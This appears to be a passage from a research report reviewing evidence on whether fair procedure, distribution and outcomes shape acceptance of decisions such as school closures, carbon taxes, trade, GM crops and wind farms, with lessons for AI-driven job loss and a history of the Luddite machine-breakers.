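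People who lose a decision also seem to doubt that anyone listened to them. *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction* (Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson, 2017) follows a dispute in an affluent Swedish municipality that the researchers call Suburbia. The council planned a school reorganisation that would have affected nearly 700 children, but after months of protest it compromised and spared some of the schools. Before and after the decision, the researchers surveyed 214 parents who had signed a petition against the plan.

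Before the decision, 95% of the parents disliked the plan. Afterwards, 47% were satisfied with the new policy. The satisfied parents became happier with local democracy, while the dissatisfied ones hardly changed their views. When the researchers controlled for how much each parent thought the politicians had listened and explained themselves, satisfaction with the decision made little difference to views of local democracy. Parents who disliked the result seem to have concluded that the politicians hadn't listened, although all the parents had been through the same process. The evidence is indirect because the researchers used satisfaction with the policy as a stand-in for winning. To protect the parents' privacy, they didn't ask whose school had been spared.

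### Listening, explaining and the time after a decision

Perhaps people care less about who makes a decision than about whether the decision-makers take notice of them. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson also tested this in a survey experiment with 975 Swedes on a proposal to liberalise immigration law. In one version, politicians decided without much public debate. In a second, they followed a lively debate closely before deciding. In a third, they also took part in the debate and explained their views.

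When politicians listened, people's willingness to comply rose by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and their trust also rose by 1.2. Explaining as well made little further difference. Getting the preferred decision raised willingness to comply by 3.1 points and trust by 3.3. Listening raised satisfaction with the decision itself by 0.6 points, while getting the preferred decision raised it by 5.2. People were no more accepting when the politicians did what most citizens wanted, once the analysis accounted for people's own preferences.

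This reasonably supports the modest claim that a fair process wins some additional acceptance. At its strongest, the effect was about a third as large as that of the outcome. Politicians probably couldn't hope for much more, because the story stated outright that they had listened, whereas the parents in Suburbia had to judge that for themselves. The comparison story also had no real public debate, so the debate itself may explain part of the benefit.

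Other experiments found that process mattered less. Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments in which people found a decision much more acceptable if it went their way, but generally no more acceptable if they had influence over it.

De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022) argue in *It's Not Over When It's Over* that what an authority does after a formal decision should also affect whether people come to accept it, because the decision is the moment when they take stock. They tested this with two survey experiments about a fictional council closing a school. The first asked 2,911 Swedes to imagine being members of the public, half of them with a friend whose child went to the school. The second asked 3,704 to imagine that their own children went there.

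*Det är inte över förrän det är över* (de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2023), a Swedish summary of the research, reports that the parents were harder to win over, as expected, but that the second experiment clearly supported the researchers' ideas. Parents accepted the school closure more readily if the council told them directly and not just through the media, explained what the closure would achieve (better teaching, for example), and let them help decide how to carry it out. Talking to parents before the decision also helped. The later steps worked whether or not the council had consulted parents beforehand, so an authority that skipped consultation can still repair some of the damage.

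Nobody in these stories could get the closure reversed, so the experiments don't show what a real right of appeal would do. De Fine Licht and colleagues also warn that real disputes, where families and villages have much at stake, may go differently. They recommend easing the harm itself, such as by ensuring that a village that loses its school still has somewhere to meet. Such help changes who loses and how much, so it concerns distributive fairness at least as much as procedure.

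Research on explanations supports the same conclusion. The meta-analysis *To justify or excuse* pooled 54 samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and how they responded to it, especially when the decision had gone against them. Excuses, in which the decision-maker denies full responsibility ("our competitors left us no choice"), worked better than justifications, in which the decision-maker accepts responsibility and argues that the decision was right. This should worry anyone who wants acceptance to depend on actual fairness, since a firm can easily invent an excuse.

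### When the outcome is a matter of principle

Some people object to a decision because they think it is morally wrong, however it affects them personally. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues argue that when people have a strong moral conviction about the right outcome, the direct effect of the outcome is so large that the fairness of the process hardly matters. On this view, someone who thinks it wrong in principle to let a machine sentence a prisoner would not accept it even if parliament had held fair hearings.

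Esaiasson and colleagues cite related survey experiments by Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist in Switzerland and the United States, in which whether the public had a voice made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. Importance differs from moral conviction, though, since someone can care intensely about a pension without seeing it as a moral question.

Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler disputed Skitka's account in 2008, arguing that people with strong moral convictions still take procedural justice into account. Both sides agree that conviction makes people care more about the outcome, but they disagree about whether process then stops mattering or only matters less by comparison. On either account, an authority that improves its process will win over at most a minority of its principled opponents.

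### Trust in the authority

The evidence that process matters is stronger for trust in an authority than for acceptance of its individual decisions. *Democracy's Infrastructure* (Grimes, 2005) studied a railway dispute in Sweden over two years and is a good example. The Swedish National Rail Administration was building a new double-track line between Malmö and Gothenburg, due to be ready in July 2000. By then less than two-thirds was complete, and disputes over the route had stalled several sections. Residents had lodged appeals and refused to give up their land.

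Grimes surveyed residents of seven communities along the line in 2000 and again in 2002. Each analysis used data from about 1,000 people. Respondents judged the process by how willing the Rail Administration was to discuss and justify its choices and by how satisfied they were with their own influence. Because the same people answered twice, Grimes could look for signs of which attitude came first.

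Among people who trusted the Rail Administration equally in 2000, those who rated its willingness to justify itself one point higher that year trusted it 0.12 points more in 2002. (Both scales ran from 0 to 6, and the calculation allowed for people's views of the railway and their trust in politicians.) One more point of trust in 2000 went with a rating of the process 0.19 points higher in 2002. So process judgements seemed to affect trust, but trust affected process judgements more.

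Grimes thought a two-year delay was too long, because people annoyed by a process lose trust straight away. A second analysis therefore dropped the delay but still controlled for people's views in 2000. The results for the two kinds of reaction were almost opposite. The coefficients below are on a common scale.

| | Trust in the Rail Administration | Acceptance of the local route |
|---|---|---|
| Its willingness to justify its choices | 0.37 | 0.06 |
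| Satisfaction with own influence | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Benefits and drawbacks of the railway | 0.14 | 0.35 |

The 0.37 falls to 0.26 after allowing for trust in politicians and in the Road Administration, and for how competent people thought the Rail Administration was. Some of what remains is probably trust colouring people's view of the process, which the calculation without a delay cannot separate out. Even so, the contrast between the columns is hard to dismiss. People judged the route mainly by what it would do to them and their town, and judged the authority mainly by whether it had explained itself. Being able to explain itself was also most useful to the Rail Administration among people with little or no trust in politicians, whom one might have expected to be the hardest to reach. (The Rail Administration helped to pay for the research.)

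An experiment in Portugal gives stronger evidence that procedure matters. In *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, Magalhães and Abril asked 939 people before the 2017 local elections to imagine their mayor choosing between restoring run-down historic buildings and making public buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor chose accessibility, either after a public meeting or in a closed one. In other versions, the mayor consulted either independent experts or party colleagues, or released the documents either before the decision or afterwards only to people who asked.

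The fair procedure raised satisfaction with the mayor's office by between 0.37 and 0.48 on a standardised scale, while getting the preferred project raised it by about 0.20. Procedure also had a larger effect than outcome on how inclined people felt to vote for the mayor. This is the reverse of the result in the Swedish experiments, even though the researchers modelled their design on them.

Several things could explain the difference. The Portuguese participants rated the mayor, not the decision. They were volunteers recruited through social networks, and some of the procedures they read about were plainly bad. Probably the most important difference is that both projects were worthwhile, so nobody lost much. The immigration experiment supports this reading, because the researchers also measured trust in the politicians, and the outcome still mattered more than twice as much as listening.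 Even for trust, procedure may matter more than outcome mainly when people have no strong feelings about the decision.

Procedure also seems to matter more when an official deals with one person than when a government makes policy for everybody. Grimes describes two American studies, both involving Tyler, that surveyed people before and after they dealt with the police or the courts. Those who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more willing to accept rulings and obey the law, even after the researchers controlled for earlier attitudes and the outcome of the case. Esaiasson (2010), in *Will citizens take no for an answer*, ran two scenario experiments in which the decision always went against the person, and the official's conduct still affected whether people accepted it. When a manager tells a worker that an AI system will take over the job, the situation is more like these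 than like a referendum, so the Swedish policy experiments may understate how much considerate treatment could matter there.

Supporters of fair procedure also argue that its benefits build up over many decisions, since losers can expect a fair chance next time. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures may build trust in the long run even if they do little for any single decision. Unfair procedures may reduce trust. Grimes describes an earlier study by Esaiasson of Sweden's 1994 referendum on joining the European Union. Opponents of joining who thought the referendum was unfair lost trust in elected politicians, while people on the winning side did not.

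People can accept an outcome they didn't want after taking part in a demanding process. The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* describes a study by André Blais, Jean-François Daoust, Ruth Dassonneville and Patrick Fournier of a citizens' assembly of about 100 people in June 2023. Even participants who didn't get the policy they preferred largely embraced the result. But people willing to give up their time for an assembly are probably more inclined than most to respect its decisions, and most people affected by a large economic change could never attend one.

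The long-run argument also depends on people winning sometimes. Kern, Marien and Muradova (2024), in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, had 2,146 Irish citizens vote in three mock referendums and chose at random who would lose. With each further loss, people became less willing to accept the decision and thought less of referendums as a way of deciding, although the procedure was the same for everyone. After losing all three, they also thought less of the political system as a whole.

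## Did fairness decide the fate of carbon taxes, trade and genetically modified crops?

Unlike mock referendums, where losing costs nobody any money, carbon taxes, freer trade and genetically modified (GM) crops are real cases in which many experts promised a net gain and large parts of the public resisted. Beliefs about who would pay explain much of the resistance to carbon taxes. With trade, people also care about what caused the losses. For both carbon taxes and trade, the evidence that a fairer procedure would have changed minds is weak. The best evidence that a fair procedure increases acceptance comes from disputes over where to build wind farms.

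### Support for carbon taxes

Economists widely regard a carbon tax as one of the cheapest ways to cut emissions, but voters often reject it. Bergquist (2024), in *Limiting support for environmental policies*, ran four experiments to find out what puts people off. The experiments followed up a 2022 meta-analysis by Bergquist and three colleagues, which combined 89 datasets covering 119,465 people in 33 countries. They calculated the average correlation between each of 15 factors and support for climate taxes and laws. The table gives some of the results.

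| Factor | Correlation with support |
|---|---|
| Perceived fairness (all measures) | 0.65 |
| Fairness of the distribution | 0.73 |
| Fairness "for me" | 0.17 |
| Belief that the policy will work | 0.54 |
| Concern about climate change | 0.48 |
| Trust in institutions | 0.23 |
| Knowledge about climate change | 0.14 |
| Income | 0.04 |

Perceived fairness shares about 42% of its variation with support for climate policy, compared with 29% for the belief that the policy will work. This ranking isn't certain, because the margins of error for the two correlations overlap (0.57 to 0.71 for fairness and 0.45 to 0.63 for effectiveness). In climate policy, perceived effectiveness is the closest measure to a belief about total gains, so the result is some evidence for the broad claim that fairness judgements predict acceptance better than the size of the total gain does.

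It does not support the procedure-first claim. The strongest correlation was with how fairly the policy shared out costs and benefits, and the team gave no separate figure for procedure. The correlations also don't control for other factors, and people who support a tax for other reasons may call it fair because they support it. The sample was 64% European, and much of the research concerned fuel taxes.

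The low figure for fairness "for me", 0.17, doesn't measure self-interest, because a driver can expect to lose money from a fuel tax and still think that it treats drivers fairly. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of more than 40,000 people in 20 countries that did cover personal gains and losses. Three beliefs predicted whether people supported a climate policy: that it would cut emissions, that it would not hurt poorer households, and that their own household would not lose.

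### Making a tax unfair on purpose

Bergquist's experiments address the problem of cause and effect by randomly assigning each American participant a version of a tax to read about. One version had a moderate price and a cost split most people would find reasonable. The others were very expensive, almost useless against emissions, or unfair. In the unfair version, citizens paid more than corporations and the poor paid more than the rich, both by 75% to 25%. The table shows support for the moderate version and how many percentage points lower it was for the others.

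| Version of the tax | Plastics tax (395 people) | Carbon tax (1,398 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Very expensive | −10 | −15.5 |
| Almost no effect on emissions | −28 | −7.2 |
| Unfair split | −47 | −54.8 |

Only 23 of the 351 people who read about the unfair carbon tax supported it. That is a huge effect for a survey experiment.

It is still hard to say how much of the effect is about fairness. All the respondents were citizens, not corporations, so the unfair split also meant bigger bills for them. Bergquist argues that cost alone can't explain the result, because the unfair tax lost far more support than the very expensive one. This is reasonable, but it depends on how extreme each version was. A 60–40 split might have lost less support than doubling the price.

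People also disagree about what split is fair. In one group of 83 participants, the 66 who thought the poor should pay less than the rich leaned liberal, while the 17 who preferred an equal split leaned conservative. In the first experiment, Bergquist let participants redesign a tax with sliders. On average, they put about 70% of the cost on corporations and the rich. Support for the plastics tax rose from 31% to 72%, and support for the meat tax from 14% to 64%. More than a quarter of participants in each group still refused a tax they had just designed.

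The fourth experiment varied distribution and procedure separately among 495 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. An unfair distribution cut support by 56.5 points. An unfair procedure cut it by 8.6 points, which could have been due to chance, and the two together cut it by 60.1. This doesn't clearly show that distribution matters more, because the test of procedure was weak. The margin of error for the effect of an unfair procedure runs from a 65% fall in the odds of support to a 12% rise. The description of the procedure also accounted for only about 1% of the variation in whether people thought the tax would be fairly implemented, while the split between rich and poor and between citizens and corporations accounted for about 21%. People judged the process mainly by the result, as they did in the Swedish experiments.

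An unfair split also reduced trust in the policymakers and made people think the tax would do less for the climate. So the beliefs that survey researchers treat as separate reasons for opposing a tax may partly reflect one general reaction to it. This is a reason to be cautious about any ranking of fairness against effectiveness, including the one in the meta-analysis.

### The Yellow Vests

In November 2018, protesters in high-visibility jackets blocked roads across France in a backlash against a planned rise in fuel taxes, and the government dropped the rise in December. Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre studied French attitudes to carbon pricing during the movement. According to a summary by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, they found that opposition came from mistaken beliefs about what the policy would cost people, how well it would work and whom it would hurt. Douenne and Fabre also found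 that changing people's beliefs changed their support by about as much as the correlations between beliefs and support implied. At least in this case, then, the correlations didn't arise only because opponents invented reasons for their position.

The beliefs that Douenne and Fabre identified include fear of personal loss as well as concern for the poor, so the Yellow Vests are not a clear example of fairness defeating an efficient policy, though they are often cited as one. A commuter who drives 60 kilometres a day could protest for both reasons, and the protest would not show which mattered more. In the 20-country survey, people who relied more on cars and had less public transport were more likely to oppose climate policies.

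In an experiment within the survey, some people saw a video about the effects of climate change in their country, which did not significantly change their views on policy. Others saw a video explaining how a carbon tax with cash transfers, a ban on combustion-engine cars and a green infrastructure programme would work and who would gain or lose, and their support rose. People also liked carbon taxes better when the revenue went to the poorest households. Fair treatment on paper is evidently not enough to win support if people don't know about it or don't believe it. In the town of 100, a plan to repay the ten losers would do little to change the vote if the ten didn't expect to get the money.

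None of the three beliefs concerns how a government reached its decision. But the questions were mostly about what the policies would do, so this survey was not a test of whether procedure matters.

### Jobs lost to trade

The economist Dani Rodrik argues that people object to trade because some of it looks like unfair competition, such as imports from factories that use child labour, more than because it makes incomes unequal. On this view, it is unjust for a worker to lose out to a sweatshop but only bad luck to lose out to a better local firm.

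Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, tested a version of this idea by showing 5,685 Americans a made-up news story about a garment factory. In the control version, the plant announced its plans for the year. In the other six versions, it was about to close, with 900 jobs at risk, and only the cause differed. Participants then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give financial help to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict garment imports.

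| Cause of the closure | Share who wanted import restrictions |
|---|---|
| No closure (control) | 9% |
| Bad management | 10% |
| New technology | 14% |
| Falling demand | 15% |
| Production moving to France | 23% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 29% |
| Production moving to Cambodia, with a mention of labour abuses | 29% |

The workers lose the same jobs in all six closures, so the size of the loss can't explain the differences. Di Tella and Rodrik conclude that people care about how losses happen as well as about the losses themselves. This differs from procedural fairness, because nobody in any of the stories got a hearing.

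Part of the gap between technology and trade may come from people matching the remedy to the problem. A tariff is an obvious remedy when a factory moves abroad but an odd one when a machine replaces the workers. The experiment gave people no option to restrict the machine, so it can't show that they tolerate job losses from technology. How they react to automation itself needs separate evidence.

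That explanation doesn't account for the six-point rise in demand for restrictions when the only change was replacing "France" with "Cambodia". Unfair competition could explain the rise, but so could prejudice against a poorer country. If Rodrik's argument fully explained it, adding a sentence about child labour and unsafe factories should have raised demand further, and it didn't. Participants may already have assumed that conditions in Cambodia were bad, or the sentence may have pushed people in opposite directions. Demand for restrictions rose by two or three points among people who leaned towards Hillary Clinton and fell by four to six among those who leaned towards Donald Trump, though these shifts could be due to chance. The experiment included no question about whether the closure was fair, so fairness remains an interpretation of the results.

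Economists usually recommend helping displaced workers instead of restricting imports, and 70% of the control group chose financial help. When jobs were lost because production moved abroad, that share fell by roughly four to seven points and support for tariffs rose. Bad management was the only cause of job loss that clearly raised support for financial help. Di Tella and Rodrik think people didn't want a tariff that would reward managers for their own mistakes. The cause of a loss affects which remedy people think is right, and money alone may not satisfy someone who believes the loss should never have happened.

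In practice, compensation probably softens opposition to trade without removing it. From 1962 until July 2022, American workers who lost their jobs to imports could apply for retraining and income support through Trade Adjustment Assistance. In a study of presidential voting between 2000 and 2004, the political scientist Yotam Margalit found that job losses from foreign competition lost the sitting president votes, but fewer in places where the government had approved more of the affected workers for this help. Those places may have differed in other ways, such as having unions that were better at applying. Still, the finding fits Stantcheva's surveys, in which people who believed the government could help those who lose from trade did not oppose free trade.

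### Gene technology in Switzerland

In 2005, Swiss voters backed a moratorium that banned commercial GM crops but still allowed research. When scientists planted GM crops in field trials in 2008, Siegrist, Connor and Keller (2012) surveyed the public about them in *Trust, Confidence, Procedural Fairness, Outcome Fairness, Moral Conviction*. They measured both procedural and outcome fairness, which is rare in this field. Both predicted acceptance of the trials, even after controlling for moral conviction, trust in industry and scientists, and the perceived competence of those in charge.

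Siegrist and colleagues' results suggest that procedural fairness mattered more to people with strong moral convictions, although the researchers had reason to expect fairness to matter only to people who didn't consider GM an important issue. This is the opposite of Skitka's account, in which strong convictions make procedure matter less, and it gives some hope to an authority facing principled opponents. But the researchers did not vary the procedure. People with strong convictions may also answer more consistently, so that someone who hates GM crops rates the trials, the process and the results all poorly. That alone would strengthen the link between procedure and acceptance.

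People also care about who does the research. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* describes an experiment in which 627 people rated proposed partnerships to study the health effects of new GM grains. Including the food company Kellogg's made people think that the research process was less fair and its results less legitimate. Adding respectable partners didn't obviously help. Kellogg's scored 3.95 for procedural fairness both on its own and with Purdue University and the American public health agency, the CDC. Only 37 and 48 people rated these two options, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

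By 2021 the Swiss authorities were preparing to extend the moratorium for a fourth time. In an article from the University of Zurich, Angela Bearth, who studies consumer behaviour at ETH Zurich, argued that the public was probably more open to GM crops than the media suggested. A poll of 1,010 voters, gfs.bern's *Survey on extending the moratorium on gene technology*, partly supports her view. Most respondents thought a general ban on genome editing was not sensible, and favoured authorising edited plants that are no different from conventionally bred ones. Yet a clear majority wanted to extend the moratorium, and most thought the country could wait until more was known.

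The Swiss ban on GM crops can be explained without unfairness. Swiss shoppers already have plenty to eat, so the ban takes away almost nothing they would notice, and even mild worry is enough to keep it in place. Fairness judgements were correlated with acceptance in Siegrist's survey, but a lack of visible benefits could have decided the fate of GM crops even if those judgements had no effect.

### A say in where the turbines go

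There is stronger evidence from wind farms that procedure matters. In *A Turbine is not only a Turbine*, Liebe, Bartczak and Meyerhoff (2016) asked 889 Germans and 912 Poles each to rate four imaginary wind farms within ten kilometres of their homes on an 11-point scale of acceptability. The wind farms varied at random in the number of turbines, who owned them, where the electricity and tax revenue went, whether the region would have more turbines than others, and whether citizens had a say at every step of the planning or none.

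People in both countries were willing to accept turbines if they could take part in the decisions, a group of local citizens owned the turbines and the region used the electricity. Participation mattered more than the distribution of turbines between regions. Bergquist found the reverse, and differences in study design probably explain much of the discrepancy. Bergquist compared an extreme distribution with a vaguely unfair procedure. In Liebe and colleagues' experiment, the procedures compared were total exclusion and a say at every step, while an unfair distribution meant only that a region had more turbines than its neighbours. Distribution in the broad sense still mattered in their experiment, since ownership and use of the electricity also concern who benefits.

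The "say" also covered the location and size of the turbines, so residents could expect to change the outcome and not just be heard. Part of the gain in acceptance from that kind of participation comes from expecting better results, in line with Thibaut and Walker's control theory.

A little participation may be enough for people to see a plan as fair. Liebe and Dobers (2020), in *Measurement of Fairness Perceptions in Energy Transition Research*, asked 3,199 Germans how fair they found plans for wind, solar or biogas plants near their homes. Respondents rated plans that gave them no say about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale than plans that gave them a partial say, but a say at every step did not raise ratings further. Putting more plants in their region than in others lowered ratings about as much as giving them no say. Fairness ratings and general support for such plants correlated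 at only 0.35 to 0.53, which means many people thought a plan fair without supporting the plants, or supported the plants but thought the plan unfair.

*Public participation, institutional trust, and distributive justice in wind and solar projects* (2026) reports a survey of 300 people in central Portugal. Residents who had taken part in consultations on wind and solar projects were more likely to feel heard and to think the benefits were fairly shared. Knowing about the environmental assessment or the licensing bodies made no difference to whether people accepted the projects. The sample is small, and people who already liked a project may have been more willing to attend the consultations.

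### From these disputes to AI

Trade is the closest parallel to AI, because some workers lose their jobs while the gains go to firms and many consumers. It suggests that people will react differently to the same number of lost jobs depending on the cause, and that promised compensation will reduce opposition if people believe the promise. Carbon taxes suggest that the public will strongly oppose a visibly lopsided split of gains and losses, and will judge the process by that split. The research on GM crops is relevant wherever AI companies pay for the studies meant to reassure people about their products.

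However, a translator displaced by AI may lose most of their income, while a carbon tax adds to a household's bills, so cash transfers that would win over a motorist could look trivial to the translator. Trade Adjustment Assistance was designed for a limited number of workers in identifiable plants. An AI transition could affect many occupations at once, and it would often be hard to prove that AI eliminated a particular job.

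A carbon tax is also a single public decision that a government can reverse, as the French government did. Much of the change from AI will come from thousands of separate decisions by employers and customers, so there will be no single bill to vote down or minister to blame. People who think the change is unfair may find it harder to stop, or may direct their anger at whatever target is available. The methods used for wind farms will apply best to data centres, which have a fixed site and known neighbours. They are harder to apply to job losses, because nobody can consult the people affected before knowing who they are.

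The Swiss could refuse GM crops with little sacrifice because they already had food. AI is harder to refuse because many people use it and would notice its absence. They therefore have a reason to accept it that is unrelated to fairness, so their approval of AI products is a poor guide to whether they accept AI's effects on their work.

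## What were the machine-breakers of 1811 to 1832 protesting against?

Many employers in the English textile districts separately chose to adopt new machinery, much as employers are now adopting AI in offices, and some of the workers who stood to lose by it broke the machines. The Luddites were textile workers in the Midlands and the North who acted, mostly in 1811 and 1812, in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The Swing rioters were farm labourers, mainly in the south and east, who attacked threshing machines between 1830 and 1832 in the name of Captain Swing, who was also imaginary.

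The machine-breakers left many machines alone, so the modern sense of "Luddite", someone who hates new technology, describes them poorly. Their choice of targets and their writings suggest that their motives differed by region.

### Stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire

In the stocking trade around Nottingham, merchants called hosiers gave out work to village knitters and paid them by the piece. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, explains why the knitters were already in trouble by 1811. Most rented their knitting frames and owed the rent even when they had no work. Piece rates were falling. Outsiders had bought frames purely to rent them out, which brought more knitters into the trade, and employers were taking on more women and apprentices.

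Knitters had long used the wide frame, the machine at the centre of the dispute, to make pantaloons, and nobody had objected. Objections began when hosiers used it to produce flat cloth, which workers cut up and sewed into cheap stockings called "cut-ups". A proper stocking came off the frame in one piece and took far more skill to make. The knitters thought cut-ups deceived customers and would ruin the trade's reputation and their wages.

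The machine-breakers began by disabling frames without damaging them. Early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold removed the jack wires from frames that were making cut-ups. The hosiers refused to compromise, and on 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd in Arnold smashed fifty frames. Later that month the hosiers recommended a return to the old prices for properly made stockings. This agreement seems to have held over the summer and failed in the autumn, when trade got worse and more hosiers turned to cut-ups.

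In November, attackers forced their way into one hosier's house, broke all the wide frames and left the standard ones. Some firms then agreed to pay more, and the knitters published an address thanking them by name, which implied that their frames were now safe. Other firms ignored the agreement, and the attacks resumed. By February 1812 the Luddites had destroyed about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames, according to *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005).

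Marxists Internet Archive's *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812* reproduces a declaration issued on 1 January 1812 from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest". The writer relied on a charter in which, the knitters believed, Charles II had allowed them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. The writer threatened to break frames that made such goods, frames whose owners paid less than the prices agreed by masters and workmen, and frames whose knitters were not paid in coin, all conditions a hosier could meet without scrapping a machine.

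Not every attack fits this pattern. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* includes a reward poster about five frames that armed men destroyed at George Ball's workshop in Lenton in January 1812. All five frames were working at the full price, and Ball's workmen signed a statement that they had no complaint against him, though they may not have felt free to say otherwise. The Luddites also smashed some frames because women worked them, so the customs they defended kept some people out of the trade as well as keeping wages up.

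A Nottingham magistrate who wrote to the government in February 1812 thought the frame-breakers' main motive throughout had been resentment of hosiers who underpaid. The magistrate noted that the frame-breakers seldom touched other property, and that when one of them took some cloth from Clifton, somebody sent it back the next day.

### Cloth finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire

Yorkshire's croppers objected more directly to machines. They trimmed the raised surface of woollen cloth with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds (Binfield, 2004, *Writings of the Luddites*). The gig mill raised the surface and the shearing frame trimmed it, which left little for a skilled cropper to do. When trade slumped, small workshops that still finished cloth by hand couldn't match the prices of the big mills, and many reluctantly bought shearing frames.

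From February 1812, men with blackened faces raided workshops around Huddersfield at night, in military order, answering to numbers instead of names. James Brook had already taken his new shearing frame apart for fear of them, but they smashed it anyway and left his hand shears undamaged. At other workshops they broke shears too. In a letter signed "Ned Ludd Clerk", the writer gave a master named Smith a week to take down his "detestable Shearing Frames" before 300 men came to destroy them, and offered no rate of pay at which Smith could keep them.

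By early April most of the small masters had given up their frames or lost them. The large mills were harder targets. When the Luddites attacked William Cartwright's fortified mill at Rawfolds, Cartwright and a guard of soldiers drove them off, and two of the attackers died of their wounds. Later that month Luddites murdered William Horsfall, another mill owner, who had reportedly promised to ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood. After that, the Luddites raided mostly for guns.

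Machine-breakers in Lancashire and Cheshire targeted the steam-powered loom, which threatened weavers who worked at home. The weavers tried and failed to negotiate limits on its use. Someone using the name "General Justice" then wrote to Thomas Garside of Stockport, giving him seven days to remove the machines that prepared thread for power looms. The writer explained that burning the factory without notice would be unjust to the other masters who rented parts of it.

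In April 1812 a crowd of more than 3,000 destroyed the looms at a Stockport factory. At Middleton, near Manchester, the defenders of Daniel Burton's mill fatally wounded five attackers. The crowd came back the next day with armed miners and wrecked Burton's house, and the firm soon announced it would stop using its power looms. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton with about 170 steam looms inside.

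The protesters' motives are hardest to separate in this region. In the same weeks, crowds seized food in Macclesfield and Manchester, some led by their own "General Ludd", and a political protest in Manchester became a riot and then an attack on a mill.

The case for the machines also circulated in print. The National Archives' documents include an 1812 Manchester handbill signed "An Old Weaver". The writer argued from aggregate gains, claiming that cheap cloth made more work for colliers, canal-diggers and smiths, and that spinners and weavers had the least reason to complain because machinery let their small children earn a living. The writer compared the rioters to ferrymen who rioted over a new bridge, and asked: "When all but a few receive benefit, what right have those few to complain?" This is the compensation test, but the writer proposed no compensation for the few who lost out.

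### What they had tried first

Most of these workers had asked the authorities for help and been refused. A statute from Edward VI's reign had long protected the croppers by banning gig mills. Manufacturers campaigned against the old laws on the woollen trade. Parliament took evidence in 1803 and 1806, and it repealed the laws in 1809 after suspending them for several years. The cotton weavers asked for a legal minimum wage, but Parliament rejected their bill in 1808.

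In Nottinghamshire the main petition to Parliament came after the violence and after the government had acted to suppress it. Breaking frames already carried up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, and in March 1812 the *Frame Breaking Act* made it punishable by death. The poet Lord Byron opposed the bill in the Lords and, according to Hansard, blamed the frames for putting men out of work and leaving them to starve. Earl Grosvenor argued that reforming abuses was the way to prevent the outrages. The Nottingham town clerk objected that informers would stop talking if their evidence could hang a man.

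The knitters then formed a committee, led by Gravenor Henson, and lobbied for a bill to regulate their trade. A select committee of the Commons considered their petitions and examined witnesses for the hosiers, who objected to the bill (report reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary, 2012). But on 24 July the Lords rejected the bill in one afternoon. Their debate, reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary's *24th July 1812* (2012), was almost entirely about total gains, and nobody proposed compensating the knitters. The Earl of Lauderdale argued that a minimum wage would lead masters to dismiss workers whenever trade was slack. The Prime Minister, the Earl of Liverpool, thought trade prospered best when legislators left it alone, and credited Britain's commercial lead to machinery.

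Frame-breaking returned to the Midlands in the winter of 1812–13, and again in 1814 and 1816. Being heard by Parliament evidently did not reconcile the knitters to their defeat, which agrees with the Swedish experiments, where a hearing did little for people who lost. This is only one case, though, and very few of the knitters could vote for the Parliament that heard them. The repeal of 1809 cannot fully explain the Yorkshire attacks, because the croppers waited nearly three years, until trade had collapsed.

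### Wage bargaining, broken customs and hard times

*The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) calls much of this activity "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters who worked at home in scattered villages, with no strike fund, could not easily hold a strike together. Smashing the frames reliably stopped production and prevented anyone else from taking over the work. Hobsbawm's best evidence is an 1814 letter from the Nottingham town clerk about one firm whose knitters mostly owned their frames and could simply stop work. Most firms controlled the frames and rented them to their knitters, and the clerk thought breaking the frames was probably the best way to put pressure on such firms.

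The attack on Ball's workshop counts against this explanation, because Ball was a hosier who had paid the agreed price, but there is little sign that such attacks were common. The Yorkshire letters also count against it, because they contain demands to remove machines whatever the wage. Hobsbawm allows for this by treating hostility to labour-saving machines as a second type of machine-breaking. Even then, he argues, workers were resisting unemployment and the loss of their customary standard of living, which included freedom and dignity as well as pay. Printers, for instance, made little trouble over power presses after 1815 but fought the later typesetting machines that threatened to downgrade them.

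The historian E. P. Thompson gave more weight to custom. His idea of a "moral economy", as Horn summarises it, was that working people had their own view of how trade should work, based on custom and partly on old laws, including the power of local magistrates to set wages. An employer who changed how people worked or were paid could break those rules, and the workers then expected the state to enforce them. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), Thompson wanted to rescue the Luddite cropper, among others, from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He thought the croppers' hostility to the new industry may have been backward-looking, but their hopes made sense given their own experience.

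On this view the Luddites thought their employers were cheating, which is very close to a fairness complaint. Their own language supports this. A Nottingham poster accused the hosier Charles Lacy of making £15,000 from fraudulent lace while reducing seven hundred workers to poverty, and of wanting "to gain riches by the misery of his Fellow Creatures". But people who write threatening letters choose words that will justify them, and anybody could sign as Ludd. One "E. Lud" who threatened a Gloucestershire clothier was a boy of fifteen.

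Thompson's argument would be weaker if workers appealed to custom only when it served their interests, and to some extent they did. The knitters did not object to the wide frame until it undercut their stockings. Coal miners, who were famously conservative and riotous, protested little against new methods that left their own position untouched. In nearly every recorded case, custom and self-interest gave workers reason to do the same thing, so it is hard to tell which motivated them.

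The behaviour of bystanders is better evidence, because they had less to lose. Hobsbawm notes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite, though many small masters must have known who broke their frames, and the town's committee had £2,000 to offer in rewards. But the Luddites threatened informers with death, and small masters had their own reasons to want the big mills to fail, so the silence suggests wide sympathy without proving it.

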